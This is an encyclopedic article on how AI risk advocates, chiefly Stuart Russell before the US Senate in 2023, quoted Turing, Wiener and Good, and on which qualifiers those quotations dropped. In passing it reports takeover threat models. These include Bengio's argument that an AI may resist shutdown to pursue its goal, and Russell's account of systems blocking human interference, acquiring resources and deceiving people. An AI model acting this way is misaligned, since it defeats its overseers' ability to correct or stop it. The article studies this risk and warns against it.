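# Turing, Wiener and Good quoted as authorities in AI risk advocacy, 2023–2025

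## What Turing, Wiener and Good wrote

Between 2023 and 2025, people who warned of danger from advanced artificial intelligence (AI) often quoted the scientists Alan Turing, Norbert Wiener and I. J. Good. Stuart Russell, a professor of computer science at the University of California, Berkeley, quoted Turing in testimony to a United States Senate subcommittee on 25 July 2023. He called Turing "the founder of computer science" and cited his 1951 warning that when AI overtakes "our feeble powers", people would have to expect machines "to take control". According to the official transcript, the Senate Judiciary Committee's *Oversight of A.I.* (2024), Russell added that people had almost completely ignored the warning.

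Turing's words come from the last paragraph of a talk he gave in Manchester. The same kinds of speeches and essays also use a sentence Wiener wrote in 1960, about making sure that the purpose people give a machine is the one they really have, and a paragraph Good wrote in 1965, about a machine cleverer than any human being that designs even cleverer machines. All three passages are short and contain qualifiers, such as "it seems probable", "at some stage" or an if-clause, which a speaker with only five minutes can easily drop. Some of these qualifiers hardly affect the claim while others are central to it, and readers need to see the original passages in context to tell which.

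### The three men

Turing (1912–1954) was a British mathematician. In a 1936 paper, he gave an exact meaning to "algorithm", a procedure that someone can carry out step by step without creative thought. He imagined a machine that reads and writes symbols on a tape, following a fixed table of instructions. He then described a universal machine, which can do the work of any other such machine once that machine's table is written on its tape. Modern computers approximate the universal machine. The logician Martin Davis explains this in his foreword to the 2012 edition of *Alan M. Turing*, Sara Turing's biography of her son. Davis adds that Alonzo Church, in Princeton, reached the paper's main theorem first, but that the idea of universality was Turing's own. During the Second World War, Turing worked at Bletchley Park, the British codebreaking centre, where he designed machines that searched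 for the settings of the German Enigma cipher machine.

In 1948 he moved to the University of Manchester, where he wrote "Computing Machinery and Intelligence" (1950), the source of the Turing test. The Royal Society elected him a Fellow in 1951 for his 1936 work. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Alan Turing* traces the AI programme of the following decades to his claim that a properly programmed computer could rival the brain. So Russell's description is not much of an exaggeration. Turing had been lecturing and writing about machine intelligence since at least 1947, when hardly anyone else had given the subject sustained thought.

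Wiener (1894–1964) was professor of mathematics at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. In a 1948 book, he named the field of cybernetics, the study of control and communication in living organisms and machines. A central idea of the field is feedback, in which a system acts, senses the result and corrects itself. Wiener's much-quoted sentence concerns machines that people cannot correct in time, so it falls within his speciality more clearly than Turing's remark about control falls within the theory of computation.

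Good (1916–2009) was a British mathematician and statistician who studied at Jesus College, Cambridge (organism.earth, *Irving John Good*), before the wartime codebreakers recruited him. The philosopher Nick Bostrom's *Superintelligence* (2014), in a passage reproduced on Bookmate, calls him the chief statistician of Turing's team. When he wrote about very intelligent machines, he held posts at Trinity College, Oxford, and at the Atlas Computer Laboratory in Chilton, England. He is the least famous of the three, and people who quote him often mention Turing alongside him.

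Turing, Wiener and Good were not entirely independent sources. Good had worked with Turing, and both knew the Manchester mathematician Max Newman. Turing and Wiener both refer to the Victorian novelist Samuel Butler when they write about machines taking control. Agreement among the three is some evidence that the idea seemed natural to people who knew the early machines, but it is weaker evidence than if three strangers had reached the same view.

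### Turing's talk to the '51 Society

*The '51 Society* was a BBC Home Service radio programme, produced at the BBC's Manchester studio, in which a panel discussed a guest's presentation. The regular panellists included Newman, the philosopher Michael Polanyi, and Peter Hilton, a younger mathematician who had worked with Turing and Newman at Bletchley Park. Copeland gives these details in his introduction to Turing's talk, *Intelligent Machinery, A Heretical Theory*. Andrew Hodges, Turing's biographer, writes in *The Alan Turing Internet Scrapbook* that Turing was happy to call himself a heretic because he knew he was contradicting what most people believed about the uniqueness of human abilities.

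The heresy in Turing's talk *Intelligent Machinery, A Heretical Theory* is that machines could think. He opens with the commonplace that "You cannot make a machine to think for you" and sets out to question it. Most of the talk is about how to make such a machine. Turing proposes starting with a fairly simple machine and educating it through a suitable range of experience until it could cope with many more situations. As Copeland explains, the machine would build up "indexes of experiences", ordered lists of the situations it had met, what it did in each, and whether the outcome was good or bad. A human teacher would probably select some of the experiences in advance. Turing discusses the consequences for humanity only at the end, in one paragraph of seven sentences.

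In the first of them, Turing asks his audience to assume, "for the sake of argument", that the machines "are a genuine possibility", and to look at what would follow from building them. He had just spent several pages arguing that such machines could exist, so the phrase doesn't signal disbelief. It does mark the point where he moves from defending that claim to exploring its consequences, and everything he says afterward depends on the assumption.

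Turing then predicts that people would object to the project unless religious toleration has advanced greatly since Galileo. Intellectuals would object too, he says, because they would be "afraid of being put out of a job". He thinks they would probably be wrong about that, because there would be "plenty to do" in trying to understand what the machines were saying and to keep up with the standard they set.

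The phrase "our feeble powers" comes in the second half of a sentence about academic employment. Turing says it "seems probable" that once machine thinking had started, "it would not take long to outstrip our feeble powers". This half-sentence, the best known in the talk, completes a joke. It begins with "for" and explains that the intellectuals will have plenty to do because the machines will soon be far ahead of them.

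Turing's joke can still rest on something he believed, and "it seems probable" is how a careful speaker reports an actual estimate. But the estimate is narrower than it looks when quoted. Turing considers it probable that once machines had begun to think, they would soon surpass people at it. He does not say how likely machines are to begin thinking, and at this point he has not yet mentioned control.

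In the sixth sentence, Turing adds two more advantages of the machines. There would be "no question of the machines dying", and they could converse with each other "to sharpen their wits". Presumably he meant that the machines would build up and share what they had learned, whereas a clever person's skill dies with the person.

Turing then concludes, "At some stage therefore we should have to expect the machines to take control", and adds that this would happen "in the way that is mentioned" in *Erewhon*, Butler's satirical novel of 1872. He gives no date beyond "at some stage". "Should" is the old British first-person conditional, equivalent to "would" today, so Turing is telling his listeners what they would have to expect in the case he has asked them to imagine. A modern reader who takes "should" as "ought to" will mistake this for an instruction. "Therefore" marks the takeover as an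 inference from the premises he has just given, which are that the machines think better than people, do not die, and learn from each other.

Turing's argument is thin. He does not explain why machines cleverer than people would end up in charge, and refers to a novel instead. He also does not say what living under machine control would be like, whether he would mind it, or what anyone should do about it. Scholars disagree about how far he meant the ending as a warning. Quoting the last sentence therefore gives readers his conclusion with very little reasoning behind it, and quoting the whole paragraph would add only a little more.

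The date that people attach to the words, 1951, is the date of the talk, and an approximate one. The Turing archive at King's College, Cambridge, holds two typescripts under the title *Intelligent machinery, a heretical theory*, which its catalogue dates "c. 1951", and a third typescript under the same title with the same date. *The '51 Society* took its name from the year in which it first went on air but ran for several years, so the name does not settle the matter either. There is no known recording of Turing's voice. (The talk is also a different text from the one he broadcast on the BBC's Third Programme in May 1951, which has its own remarks about machines overtaking people.)

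It is harder to establish when the talk was first printed. Turing did not publish it himself, and Hodges notes in *Alan Turing's Scientific Papers* that much of his work, including typescripts of talks, never appeared in a journal of the day. *Philosophia Mathematica* printed the text in 1996, introducing it as a "posthumous essay" and the first in a series of documents "otherwise not readily available". That wording allows for an earlier printing in a scarce book. An obvious candidate is Sara Turing's biography of her son, which the Cambridge firm of Heffer published in 1959 and which was unobtainable for many years before Cambridge University Press reissued it in 2012. Its chapter on "Broadcasts and Intelligent Machinery" has only two pages in the reissue, too few for the whole talk, but a later chapter called "Computing Machinery" has eight, which would be enough.

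One of the copies at King's is six sheets long and numbered 96 to 101, as if somebody had typed it as part of something longer. That could be a book manuscript, although the catalogue does not connect it with Sara Turing's. The talk was certainly in print by 1996, and possibly as early as 1959. Turing died in 1954, so he never saw it in print, and for years after 1951 hardly anyone who had missed the talk could have read the sentence that people now quote as his warning.

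### Wiener's lecture in Chicago

Wiener gave a lecture on 27 December 1959 to the Committee on Science in the Promotion of Human Welfare, at the Chicago meeting of the American Association for the Advancement of Science. The association's journal, *Science*, printed an adapted version on 6 May 1960 as *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation* (Wiener, 1960). In it, Wiener reviewed the predictions he had made in *Cybernetics* some 13 years earlier and addressed other scientists about a danger he clearly took seriously.

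The learning machines Wiener could cite played board games. A checkers program could beat its programmer after 10 to 20 hours of play and training, and chess programs had reached the level of a fair amateur. He concluded from these programs that machines can exceed some of their designers' limits, and that this may make them both effective and dangerous.

The sentence people quote from Wiener is 72 words long, and the first 43 are a condition. The condition is that people use a machine for their own purposes but "cannot efficiently interfere once we have started it", because its action is "so fast and irrevocable" that they do not have the data to step in before it is over. Wiener advises that in such a case "we had better be quite sure" that the machine's purpose is the one "which we really desire and not merely a colorful imitation of it".

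In this sentence, Wiener describes a kind of machine and gives unhedged advice to anyone who uses one. He does not predict that anyone will build such machines, or that their builders will get the purpose wrong. The machine he describes finishes acting before the people in charge know enough to intervene. It does not resist correction or hide what it is doing. Someone who applies the advice to a particular system therefore has to show, or assume, that the people running it could not intervene in time. If they could, the advice may still be good, but Wiener's sentence no longer supports it.

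Dropping Wiener's if-clause misstates what his sentence says but more or less preserves his general attitude of alarm. A few lines earlier he writes, with no condition about speed, that disaster is to be expected in the real world, as in fairy tales, wherever "two agencies essentially foreign to each other" work together towards a common purpose. He also refers to "the catastrophe foreseen by Butler of the dominance of the machine", and says that it comes nearer as machines grow more efficient and work at a higher psychological level. Turing mentioned the same novelist in passing, at the end of a paragraph with a joke in it, but Wiener scolds the people who had "pooh-poohed" the dangers that Butler described.

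### Good's chapter

Good wrote at far greater length than the other two. His *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965) takes up more than fifty pages in volume 6 of the book series *Advances in Computers*. It grew out of talks he gave in October 1962, at a Los Angeles conference on communication in biology, and in January 1963, at a meeting of electrical and electronics engineers. He finished a first draft in April 1963 and amended it slightly in May 1964. Most of the chapter concerns the brain. Good wanted to explain memory and meaning by a theory of "subassemblies", groups of neurons that work together, because he expected the first very intelligent machine to contain large artificial neural circuits. People quote a single paragraph, which opens a section of about four pages on what such a machine would be worth.

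Good begins the paragraph by defining an ultraintelligent machine as one that can "far surpass all the intellectual activities of any man however clever". A machine that beat everybody at nearly everything would not qualify. Because designing machines is an intellectual activity, he argues, an ultraintelligent machine "could design even better machines". He concludes that there would then "unquestionably" be an "intelligence explosion", his term for the rapid growth in machine intelligence, and that human intelligence would be "left far behind".

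Good doesn't hedge "unquestionably", though he is more tentative elsewhere in the work. Two paragraphs later he finds it only "fairly probable" that a machine of ordinary human ability could reach ultraintelligence at double the cost. He thinks the first such machine is "most likely" to use artificial neural circuits, and he offers "no apology" for the speculative nature of the whole work, since he believes speculation should be at its highest in the early stages of any endeavour. He supports "unquestionably" with the definition and a pointer to three items in his bibliography, and whether that is enough is open to dispute. But a person who quotes Good as certain that ultraintelligence would lead to an explosion is quoting him correctly. He was nearly as sure in a 1959 IBM research lecture, *Speculations on perceptrons and other automata*, where he said that once a good enough machine was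 at work designing a better one, an "explosion" would "clearly occur" (Good, 1959).

Good wrote that an intelligence explosion would "unquestionably" follow if an ultraintelligent machine were built. He did not apply that word to whether or when one would be built.

In the final and most famous sentence of the argument, Good writes that the first ultraintelligent machine "is the last invention that man need ever make", provided the machine is "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control". This docility condition applies only to the claim about the last invention. On Good's account, a disobedient machine would set off an intelligence explosion just as well. "Need" means that people with a docile machine would not have to invent anything more, since the machine would do it better. The full sentence describes a large benefit and what has to be true for people to get it. Without the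 condition, it can sound like a plain promise or, to someone expecting the worst, a prediction that nobody will be left to invent things.

The condition is also odd because it requires the machine to be willing to tell people how to control it, rather than requiring people to know how themselves. In the 1959 lecture, Good had emphasized the machines' aims instead. He said the outcome could be a utopia or "the extermination of the human race", depending on how the machines handled the problem, and that the important thing was to give them "the aim of serving human beings". He was blunter about the stakes there than anywhere in the famous paragraph. After stating the condition, Good remarks that it is curious how seldom "this point" comes up outside science fiction, and that science fiction is sometimes worth taking seriously.

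Good's chapter, however, opens with the sentence "The survival of man depends on the early construction of an ultra-intelligent machine". The same sentence opens the abstract in the catalogue of Virginia Tech, whose statistics department reissued the chapter's opening pages in 2005. Yet the writer James Barrat, in an extract from his book *Our Final Invention* that Gizmodo published, observed that people who quote Good's paragraph on the intelligence explosion almost always leave this sentence out.

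Good comes closest to defending the sentence two pages later, in a half-comic attempt to price the machine. Someone had estimated the economist John Maynard Keynes's worth to the world at 100,000 million pounds or more. Good says an ultraintelligent machine would be worth far more, "although the sign is uncertain", meaning that its value might be hugely negative. He then suggests a "megakeynes", a million times the value of Keynes, because the machine would give humanity "a good chance of surviving indefinitely". In the next sentence he raises "the opposite possibility, that the human race will become redundant". He expects the machines to create social problems, but thinks they might solve those along with the problems "created by microbes and men".

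These remarks are consistent if Good thought that humanity's prospects were poor without the machine and that the machine was a gamble with a good chance of success. Survival would then depend on building it early, even though nobody could be sure beforehand whether it would do good or harm. He does not spell this out, and he may simply have written the chapter in two moods. Either way, he wanted the machine built soon. The famous paragraph does not show this on its own, and a speaker who uses it to argue for delay is citing a man who argued for haste in the same chapter. Good's reasoning about the explosion can be right whatever he concluded from it, but his authority is harder to invoke in support of delay, because his considered judgement, as far as the chapter gives one, favoured building the machine.

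### The qualifiers

The table lists the qualifications that Turing, Wiener and Good attached to their claims, quoted where they are short enough. It also includes claims that they did not qualify.

| Author | Claim | Qualifier in the original | What it limits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Turing | Machines soon outstrip human powers | "for the sake of argument" | The existence of the machines, which he supposes for the whole paragraph |
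| | | "it seems probable" | His confidence in the claim |
| | | "once the machine thinking method had started" | The starting point for "not take long" |
| Turing | Machines take control | "At some stage" | The date, which he leaves open |
| | | "we should have to expect" | The setting: what people would expect in the supposed case |
| | | "in the way that is mentioned" in *Erewhon* | The manner of the takeover |
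| Wiener | Be quite sure of the machine's purpose | "cannot efficiently interfere once we have started it" | The machines to which the advice applies |
| | | "so fast and irrevocable" | The reason why people cannot interfere |
| Good | An ultraintelligent machine designs better ones | "could" | An ability; he does not say that it will |
| Good | An intelligence explosion follows | None: "unquestionably" | Nothing, once an ultraintelligent machine exists |
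| Good | It is the last invention people need make | "provided that the machine is docile enough" | The benefit; the explosion does not depend on it |
| Good | The machine is worth far more than Keynes | "although the sign is uncertain" | Whether the value is a gain or a loss |
| Good | Human survival depends on building it early | None | Nothing |

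## Stuart Russell's statements to the US Senate, 2023

Russell quoted or paraphrased Turing's closing paragraph in three texts for the United States Senate in 2023. For a subcommittee hearing on 25 July, he submitted a long written testimony and gave a short spoken opening statement. The other witnesses were Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, and Yoshua Bengio, a computer scientist at the University of Montreal. The third text was a written statement for a Senate forum on 6 December about "Risk, Alignment, & Guarding Against Doomsday Scenarios". Russell kept most of Turing's qualifiers in the two written texts but dropped them in the spoken statement.

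### Three versions of one passage

In *Written Testimony of Stuart Russell*, Russell asks how people can "maintain power, forever," over entities more powerful than themselves, and how they can ensure that AI systems are safe. He writes that Turing "answered this question in 1951" and quotes two sentences from a talk Turing gave that year, with an ellipsis between them. A footnote gives the talk's title, its audience and the archive that holds the typescript.

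In his December *Written Statement of Stuart Russell*, Russell (2023) used the same quotation and footnote but wrote that Turing "viewed the problem as insoluble". In his spoken testimony in July, according to the Senate Judiciary Committee's official record, he said that Turing "warned in 1951" about what to expect "once AI outstrips our feeble powers".

| Turing's talk | Written, 25 July | Spoken, 25 July | Written, 6 December | Effect of the change |
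|---|---|---|---|---|
| "for the sake of argument" | Absent | Absent | Absent | Hides that Turing is supposing the machines exist |
| "it seems probable" | Kept | Absent | Kept | Removes his estimate of likelihood |
| "once the machine thinking method had started" | Kept | "once AI" | Kept | Moves the starting point |
| "it would not take long to outstrip our feeble powers" | Kept | "outstrips our feeble powers" | Kept | Turns a prediction into a condition |
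| The machines do not die, and they "sharpen their wits" together | Ellipsis | Absent | Ellipsis | Removes two reasons for the conclusion |
| "At some stage therefore" | Kept | Absent | Kept | Brings the takeover closer to the overtaking |
| "we should have to expect the machines to take control" | Kept | Kept | Kept | None |
| "in the way that is mentioned" in *Erewhon* | Absent | Absent | Absent | Removes the manner of the takeover |
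| No corresponding words | "answered this question" | "warned" | "viewed the problem as insoluble" | Tells the audience how to take the passage |

The written quotation is accurate in every word and marks the omission of Turing's middle sentence with an ellipsis. That sentence contains two of his three premises, so without it "therefore" seems to follow from superior thinking alone. Russell also ends the quotation with a full stop after "control", where Turing's sentence goes on to mention *Erewhon*. This cut matters less, because the reader loses only the literary reference and the manner of takeover it stood for.

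In his spoken remarks, Russell shortened the 35-word quotation to 16 words and changed what "once" referred to. Turing predicted that once machines began to think, they would soon overtake people. Russell made the overtaking itself the condition and left out the prediction that it would happen. His omission of "it seems probable" is less serious as a result, because those words qualified the missing prediction, and he did not tell the senators that Turing was sure machines would surpass people.

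Dropping "at some stage" does more harm. Turing left open how long machines would take to gain control after surpassing humans, but a listener in July could easily have thought that one would immediately follow the other. Russell had also just given a rough date to an event Turing left undated, by saying that many researchers "now see AGI on the horizon". He defined AGI, or artificial general intelligence, as machines that match or exceed human capabilities "in every relevant dimension".

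Turing could not have used the term "AI" in 1951. Russell himself traces it to a 1956 workshop at Dartmouth College in his written testimony. "AI" is a fair translation of Turing's phrase "the machine thinking method", but senators who had come to discuss ChatGPT would probably have thought first of the products then on sale.

The official record has no quotation marks around Turing's words, so readers cannot tell where Turing stops and Russell starts. Russell's research centre at Berkeley, the Center for Human-Compatible AI, posted another version of the speech as a transcript, titled *AI Regulation*. *AI Regulation* puts quotation marks around both halves of the remark, with an ellipsis between them, and so presents as one sentence by Turing what Russell had assembled from two. (Turing also wrote "outstrip", not "outstrips".) The centre's version lacks several phrases in the official record,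 such as "in my view" before Russell's remark that language models are not AGI. It is probably the script he spoke from, and the official record is the better guide to what he said.

### Whether Turing thought the problem insoluble

Russell's December interpretation goes further beyond Turing's text than anything he said in July. In the paragraph Russell quotes, Turing says that people would have to expect machines to take control. He does not discuss how people could keep control, or whether they could. Someone can expect an outcome without thinking it impossible to prevent. Perhaps nobody would try to stop it, or people would start too late, or they would not much mind.

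Still, the gloss has some basis. Russell asks how to keep power "forever", and by that standard any takeover, however distant, means that people have failed. His July phrase "answered this question" already implied this, because it presents Turing as replying that humanity does not stay in charge. But the question is Russell's, and predicting that people will fail is a weaker claim than saying they cannot succeed.

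Turing did mention a means of control in another text of the same year. In *Is There Danger Ahead With AI?* (2019), the AI researcher Yorick Wilks quotes him on how people might keep machines subservient, perhaps by "turning off the power at strategic moments". Turing begins with "Even if we could", so he does not claim that the method would work. His point is that people would "feel greatly humbled" anyway. But the passage Wilks quotes does not say that no method could work, although this was an obvious place for Turing to say so if he believed it.

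Russell disagrees with the pessimism that he attributes to Turing. According to a University of Pittsburgh notice for one of his lectures, Turing was right to be concerned but "wrong to think that doom is inevitable". The lecture's alternative was a new kind of AI that is provably beneficial to humans. This helps explain the word "insoluble", which describes a view that Russell means to answer. In the December statement, however, he offers no rebuttal next to the quotation, so a senator could have concluded that the founder of computer science had judged the task hopeless and that Russell agreed with him. The wording "Turing expected the machines to take control" would have been accurate and hardly longer.

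### The ignored warning and the email from aliens

In both July texts, Russell follows Turing's words with a complaint and a joke. He wrote that "We have largely ignored this warning", and said in the hearing room that it had been "pretty much completely ignored". In the joke, an alien civilization emails humanity to announce that it is coming and gets an out-of-office reply. Russell added that, fortunately, humanity is now back and has read the email.

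The comparison is meant to help people judge the situation without their habits of thought about computers. If a more powerful civilization announced that it was on its way, it would be absurd to wait until it landed to prepare, even if it was decades off and nobody knew whether it meant any harm. Russell thinks the arrival of machines more capable than humans calls for the same foresight. He wrote that the aliens would arrive "in 50 years", but described their arrival as "impending" when he spoke.

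The joke also makes AI's arrival sound more certain than Turing did. Aliens who announce a visit presumably know their plans, whereas Turing was reasoning from a supposition. And unlike the aliens, AI will arrive only if people build it. Russell obviously knows this, since much of his testimony is about what governments should require of AI developers.

If the warning that Russell compares to an email is Turing's own text, hardly anyone had the chance to ignore it before the talk reached print, which took a long time.

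The complaint of neglect is much fairer if it refers to the warning. Wiener and Good published versions of the warning in the 1960s, where other scientists could read them. Russell's written testimony also gives some evidence of neglect. In 2023, foundations and private individuals were still paying for most AI safety research, and the US National Science Foundation (NSF) had only recently started a small programme. By the investor Ian Hogarth's count, eight organizations had raised $20 billion in three months to develop AGI. Russell says this was about ten times the NSF's entire budget for the same period.

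However, Russell had by then worked on the control problem for about a decade, and his footnotes list several books about it. "Largely ignored" fits these facts, but "pretty much completely" is an overstatement, and he described his own research only a few sentences after saying it.

### What the quotation was there to support

Russell used Turing to introduce the problem of control, then argued for it on other grounds. His main argument is what he calls the King Midas problem, after the king who wished that everything he touched would turn to gold and then could not eat because his food did too. If designers badly specify the fixed objective an AI system pursues, the system achieves what they wrote down instead of what they wanted. Russell's example is the software that picks what people see on social media. Companies trained it to maximize clicks, and he says it learned to manipulate users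 and polarize societies. A more intelligent system could also block human interference, acquire resources and deceive people to achieve a badly specified objective.

That account describes how people might lose control, which Turing's paragraph does not. It is close to Wiener's point about a machine's purpose. Russell quotes Wiener elsewhere, but he named neither Wiener nor Good in the three Senate texts.

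Russell also wanted governments to license companies that provide AI and to register their systems, their hardware and possibly their largest training runs. He noted that restaurants need about ten kinds of permit to open. He supported a new federal agency because the field changes too fast for Congress to keep up by passing bills. Companies would have to withdraw a system immediately if it crossed certain lines, such as defaming real people, copying itself or breaking into other computers, and they would need a proven way to shut down every copy. In his December statement, Russell focused on one principle, that developers must show regulators that a system is safe before they release it, as the makers of aircraft and medicines do.

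Most of Russell's proposals do not depend on the quotation from Turing. Existing systems were already producing defamatory statements, and Russell cited cases. The rules about self-copying and shutdown do concern control, but he had the Midas argument to support those. He also conceded that nobody yet knew how to write a rule that would prohibit only the systems that threaten human survival, so he asked for basic requirements that he called "necessary but not sufficient". The quotation gave senators no further reason to believe that licensing would work.

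Russell's cautious, technical assessment of the AI systems of the day relied even less on the quotation. He said that large language models such as ChatGPT, which are trained to predict the next word in a text, were "probably a piece of the AGI puzzle", but that nobody knew the shape of the piece. He did not consider them general-purpose AI in themselves. In his account, they had no memory beyond the text they were processing, and they could not deliberate for long because each input passed through a fixed number of processing layers before output began. They still got multi-digit addition wrong after millions of examples. ChatGPT had said that an elephant is bigger than a cat and, immediately afterwards, that neither is bigger than the other.

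He thought it unlikely that more data and computing power would produce AGI by themselves, and listed three conceptual breakthroughs that he believed were still necessary: a consistent internal model of the world, learning that accumulates over time, and planning over long periods. Predicting when they would come was "very difficult". (This was a judgement about mid-2023. Later models can reason at length before they answer, for example.)

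Turing predicted that machines would rapidly overtake humans "once the machine thinking method had started". In his account of language models, Russell leaves open whether it had started by July 2023, and he never connects that account to Turing's prediction. The quotation cannot settle the question, because Turing gives no test for when machine thinking has begun.

Russell urged Congress to prepare anyway. He said many groups were working on the weaknesses he had listed, and every AI researcher he had spoken to in the past year felt that AGI was closer than they had thought. He also told how, in September 1933, someone asked Ernest Rutherford, the leading nuclear physicist of his time, whether people might unlock the energy of the atom within 25 or 30 years. Rutherford replied that anyone who looked for power there was "talking moonshine". The next morning the physicist Leo Szilard read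 about Rutherford's reply, went for a walk and invented the nuclear chain reaction.

In the same testimony, Russell treats Turing's remark about the future as a warning to heed and another great scientist's as a mistake to learn from, which is slightly inconsistent. He concludes from the mistake that "betting against human ingenuity is foolhardy". That is as much a reason to think somebody will work out how to control very capable machines as it is to think somebody will build them, so it counts against calling the control problem insoluble.

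### Bengio's testimony

Bengio was at least as worried as Russell but made his case without quoting Turing, Wiener or Good. *Written Testimony of Professor Yoshua Bengio* (Bengio, 2023) mentions Turing in connection with the Turing Award, which Bengio shared in 2018, and the test that Turing proposed in 1950. It does not mention Wiener or Good. Bengio considered that AI had reached the milestone set by Turing's test, since people now found it hard to tell in a text chat whether they were talking to a machine, but he added that this did not mean human-level AI had arrived. In the hearing itself, only Russell mentioned any of the three men.

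Yet Bengio made a point very similar to the sentence that Russell cut, about machines that do not die and that learn from each other. He argued that AI systems would probably surpass people because they run on digital computers, which lets them learn from many sources at once across connected machines and "last virtually indefinitely". Bengio credited the point to Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of the same kind of AI, who had made it at a recent conference. Hinton, who was alive in 2023, knew these systems and could answer a senator's questions about them.

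Bengio explained how people could lose control of an AI system. A system with almost any goal may conclude that it has to stay switched on to achieve it, which would make anyone trying to switch it off an obstacle. He said that this might sound like science fiction but was "sound and real computer science". Senators could examine each step of his argument, whereas Turing had linked his premise to his conclusion with only the word "therefore".

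### How the spoken version spread

Russell's joke about the email was the part of his remarks that caught on at the hearing. Senator Richard Blumenthal, the chair, did not mention Turing. He began his questions with Rutherford's "moonshine" remark, which he had read in Russell's written testimony, and went on to say that people must be back in the office to answer the email, which he called "a siren blaring for everyone to hear and see".

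Ten days later, the Center for AI Policy, an advocacy group, published a selection of quotations from the hearing, *Takeaways From July 25 Senate Judiciary Hearing* (2023). The first of its four extracts from Russell is the spoken remark about Turing, together with the complaint that people had "pretty much completely ignored" it. The wording matches the official record, but Russell was paraphrasing Turing and had left out the qualifiers "it seems probable" and "at some stage". The selection does not mention that he submitted a fuller version on the same day. It also omits his remark, made less than a minute earlier, that language models "do not constitute AGI".

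### The Reith Lectures and the wrong dates

Russell had used the Turing passage before he testified to the Senate. In December 2021 he became the first computer scientist to give the BBC's Reith Lectures, according to the Center for Human-Compatible AI's *Stuart Russell* (2021). At the first lecture he said that "we are a long way from achieving general purpose AI", as The Herald, a Scottish newspaper, reported, and then told the Rutherford story. Nineteen months later he told senators that many researchers saw AGI on the horizon. He quoted Turing alongside both assessments, so the quotation can hardly be evidence for either.

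People who wrote about the lectures confused the dates of Turing's remarks. Prospect's *How dangerous is AI?* (2021), by a writer who had attended the first lecture, introduces Turing's 1950 paper "Computing Machinery and Intelligence" and then says he made the remark about "our feeble powers" "at the time". The article's next sentence, about machines that might think more intelligently than people, comes from the text in which Turing considered turning off the power. The article then returns to the '51 Society talk for his remark about machines taking control. A reader would think all three remarks were part of one argument in the same paper.

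*Ethics and Artificial Intelligence*, a post on the health-information forum HIFA, is less accurate than the magazine. It wrongly dates the passage to 1936 and runs it into Russell's definition of intelligence, that humans are intelligent insofar as their actions achieve their objectives, and attributes both to Turing. Both the magazine and the post omit "it seems probable". Russell may have left the phrase out of his lecture, although the two writers could each have cut it.

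A commentary on Russell from the Association for Progressive Communications (APC) gives the right year but misquotes Turing. It says "we should expect" the machines to take control, which sounds more like advice than Turing's "we should have to expect".

The 1950 date changes the story more than the other slips do. "Computing Machinery and Intelligence" appeared in a philosophy journal in Turing's lifetime and became one of the most famous papers about AI. If it had contained the remark about control, generations of researchers would have read the warning and carried on regardless, and Russell's complaint that people ignored it would be far more damning than it is, given the history of the typescript.

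## Whether Turing meant his remark as a warning

When Russell told the Senate that Turing had "warned" people about machines, he took a side in a scholarly dispute, perhaps without meaning to. Some Turing scholars think he was making fun of people who feared intelligent machines, while others think his joke had a serious purpose. There is no recording of him, so the evidence is his scripts, the novel he cited and the memories of people who knew him.

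People who knew Turing remembered him as funny and in earnest at the same time, so a joking tone is poor evidence that he did not mean what he said. Newman wrote in 1954 of the "comical but brilliantly apt analogies" with which Turing explained his ideas. Denis Williams, a fellow mathematician at King's College, Cambridge, recalled that with him "jest and earnestness were often closely intermingled". Turing's mother, Sara, writes that her non-expert friends thought the speakers in a BBC debate on thinking machines in January 1952, Turing among them, had presented the subject "most amusingly". She also writes that he "vigorously maintained" in that programme that machines could be said to think.

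### The machines in *Erewhon*

Turing said that machines would take control "in the way that is mentioned" in Samuel Butler's *Erewhon*, so part of his meaning depends on the novel. Butler first raised the idea in June 1863, in a letter to a newspaper in Christchurch, New Zealand, signed "Cellarius". He developed it most fully in three chapters of *Erewhon*, according to *Past Visions of Artificial Futures* (2018), a history of ideas about machines that evolve.

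The novel's narrator visits a country whose people long ago destroyed most of their machines. He translates the book that persuaded them to do it. Its author argues that machines are developing far faster than animals or plants ever did, that they will supplant human beings, and that people must put "an immediate stop to all further mechanical progress". The Erewhonians eventually scrapped everything invented in the previous 271 years, a cutoff they agreed on after years of argument.

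This author fears that machines will take over without a battle. He points out that most machines are "produced systematically by other machines", with people as the go-betweens. People who use better machines prosper while others fall behind, so people have every reason to keep improving the machines. *Past Visions of Artificial Futures* describes this as humans and machines evolving together, driven by market economics. People come to depend on the machines for their living and end up as their servants. Because bondage arrives "noiselessly and by imperceptible approaches", nobody is shocked into resisting.

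If Turing meant "in the way" literally, he expected people to lose control by slowly becoming dependent on machines, not through a revolt or a sudden seizure of power. But his machines differ from Butler's, which need people to feed and repair them. Turing's are cleverer than people and sharpen their wits on each other. He may have mentioned Butler only as a familiar reference for the idea of machines taking control.

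The machines never take control in *Erewhon*. The people see the danger, or think they do, and prevent it by making ridiculous sacrifices. The book is therefore awkward to cite for the view that people cannot keep control, which is roughly what Russell attributed to Turing with the word "insoluble".

Those who think Turing was joking point out that *Erewhon* is a satire, but readers have disagreed about its target from the start. Some reviewers took the machine chapters as an attempt to make Darwin's theory of evolution look absurd. Butler said in his *Preface to Second Edition* that nothing could have been further from his intention. In a letter to Darwin (*From Samuel Butler 11 May 1872*), he worried about being "misrepresented as disbelieving in things which I believe most firmly". He was defending his belief in evolution, so the letter isn't evidence that he feared machines, but it shows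 that he could build a comic argument out of a theory he accepted. Turing could have done the same.

Turing may also have borrowed the reference to *Erewhon* from an opponent. In June 1949 *The Times* printed his opinion that machines might one day compete with the human intellect "on equal terms". A Benedictine monk, Dom Illtyd Trethowan, wrote to the paper that even materialists would want to guard themselves, "like Butler's Erewhonians", against machines that might turn hostile. Two years later Turing ended his talk by referring to the same novel. The connection is a guess, because he had been fond of *Erewhon* since his late teens and could have thought of it himself. His mother thought the book possibly set him thinking about building an intelligent machine, so he may not have read it as a warning.

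### The BBC talk of May 1951

Turing made his remark about turning off the power in *Can Digital Computers Think?*, a talk the BBC broadcast on 15 May 1951 and repeated in July. It was the second of five talks on computers by different speakers, and it contains his most direct language about danger.

Most of the talk is a sober argument that a universal machine with enough speed and storage could imitate a brain, if the brain is a sort of machine whose behaviour can in principle be predicted by calculation. Turing thought the machine would probably have to be at least a hundred times as large as the Manchester computer. He admitted that nobody knew how to write the program, but was "inclined to believe" that somebody would find it.

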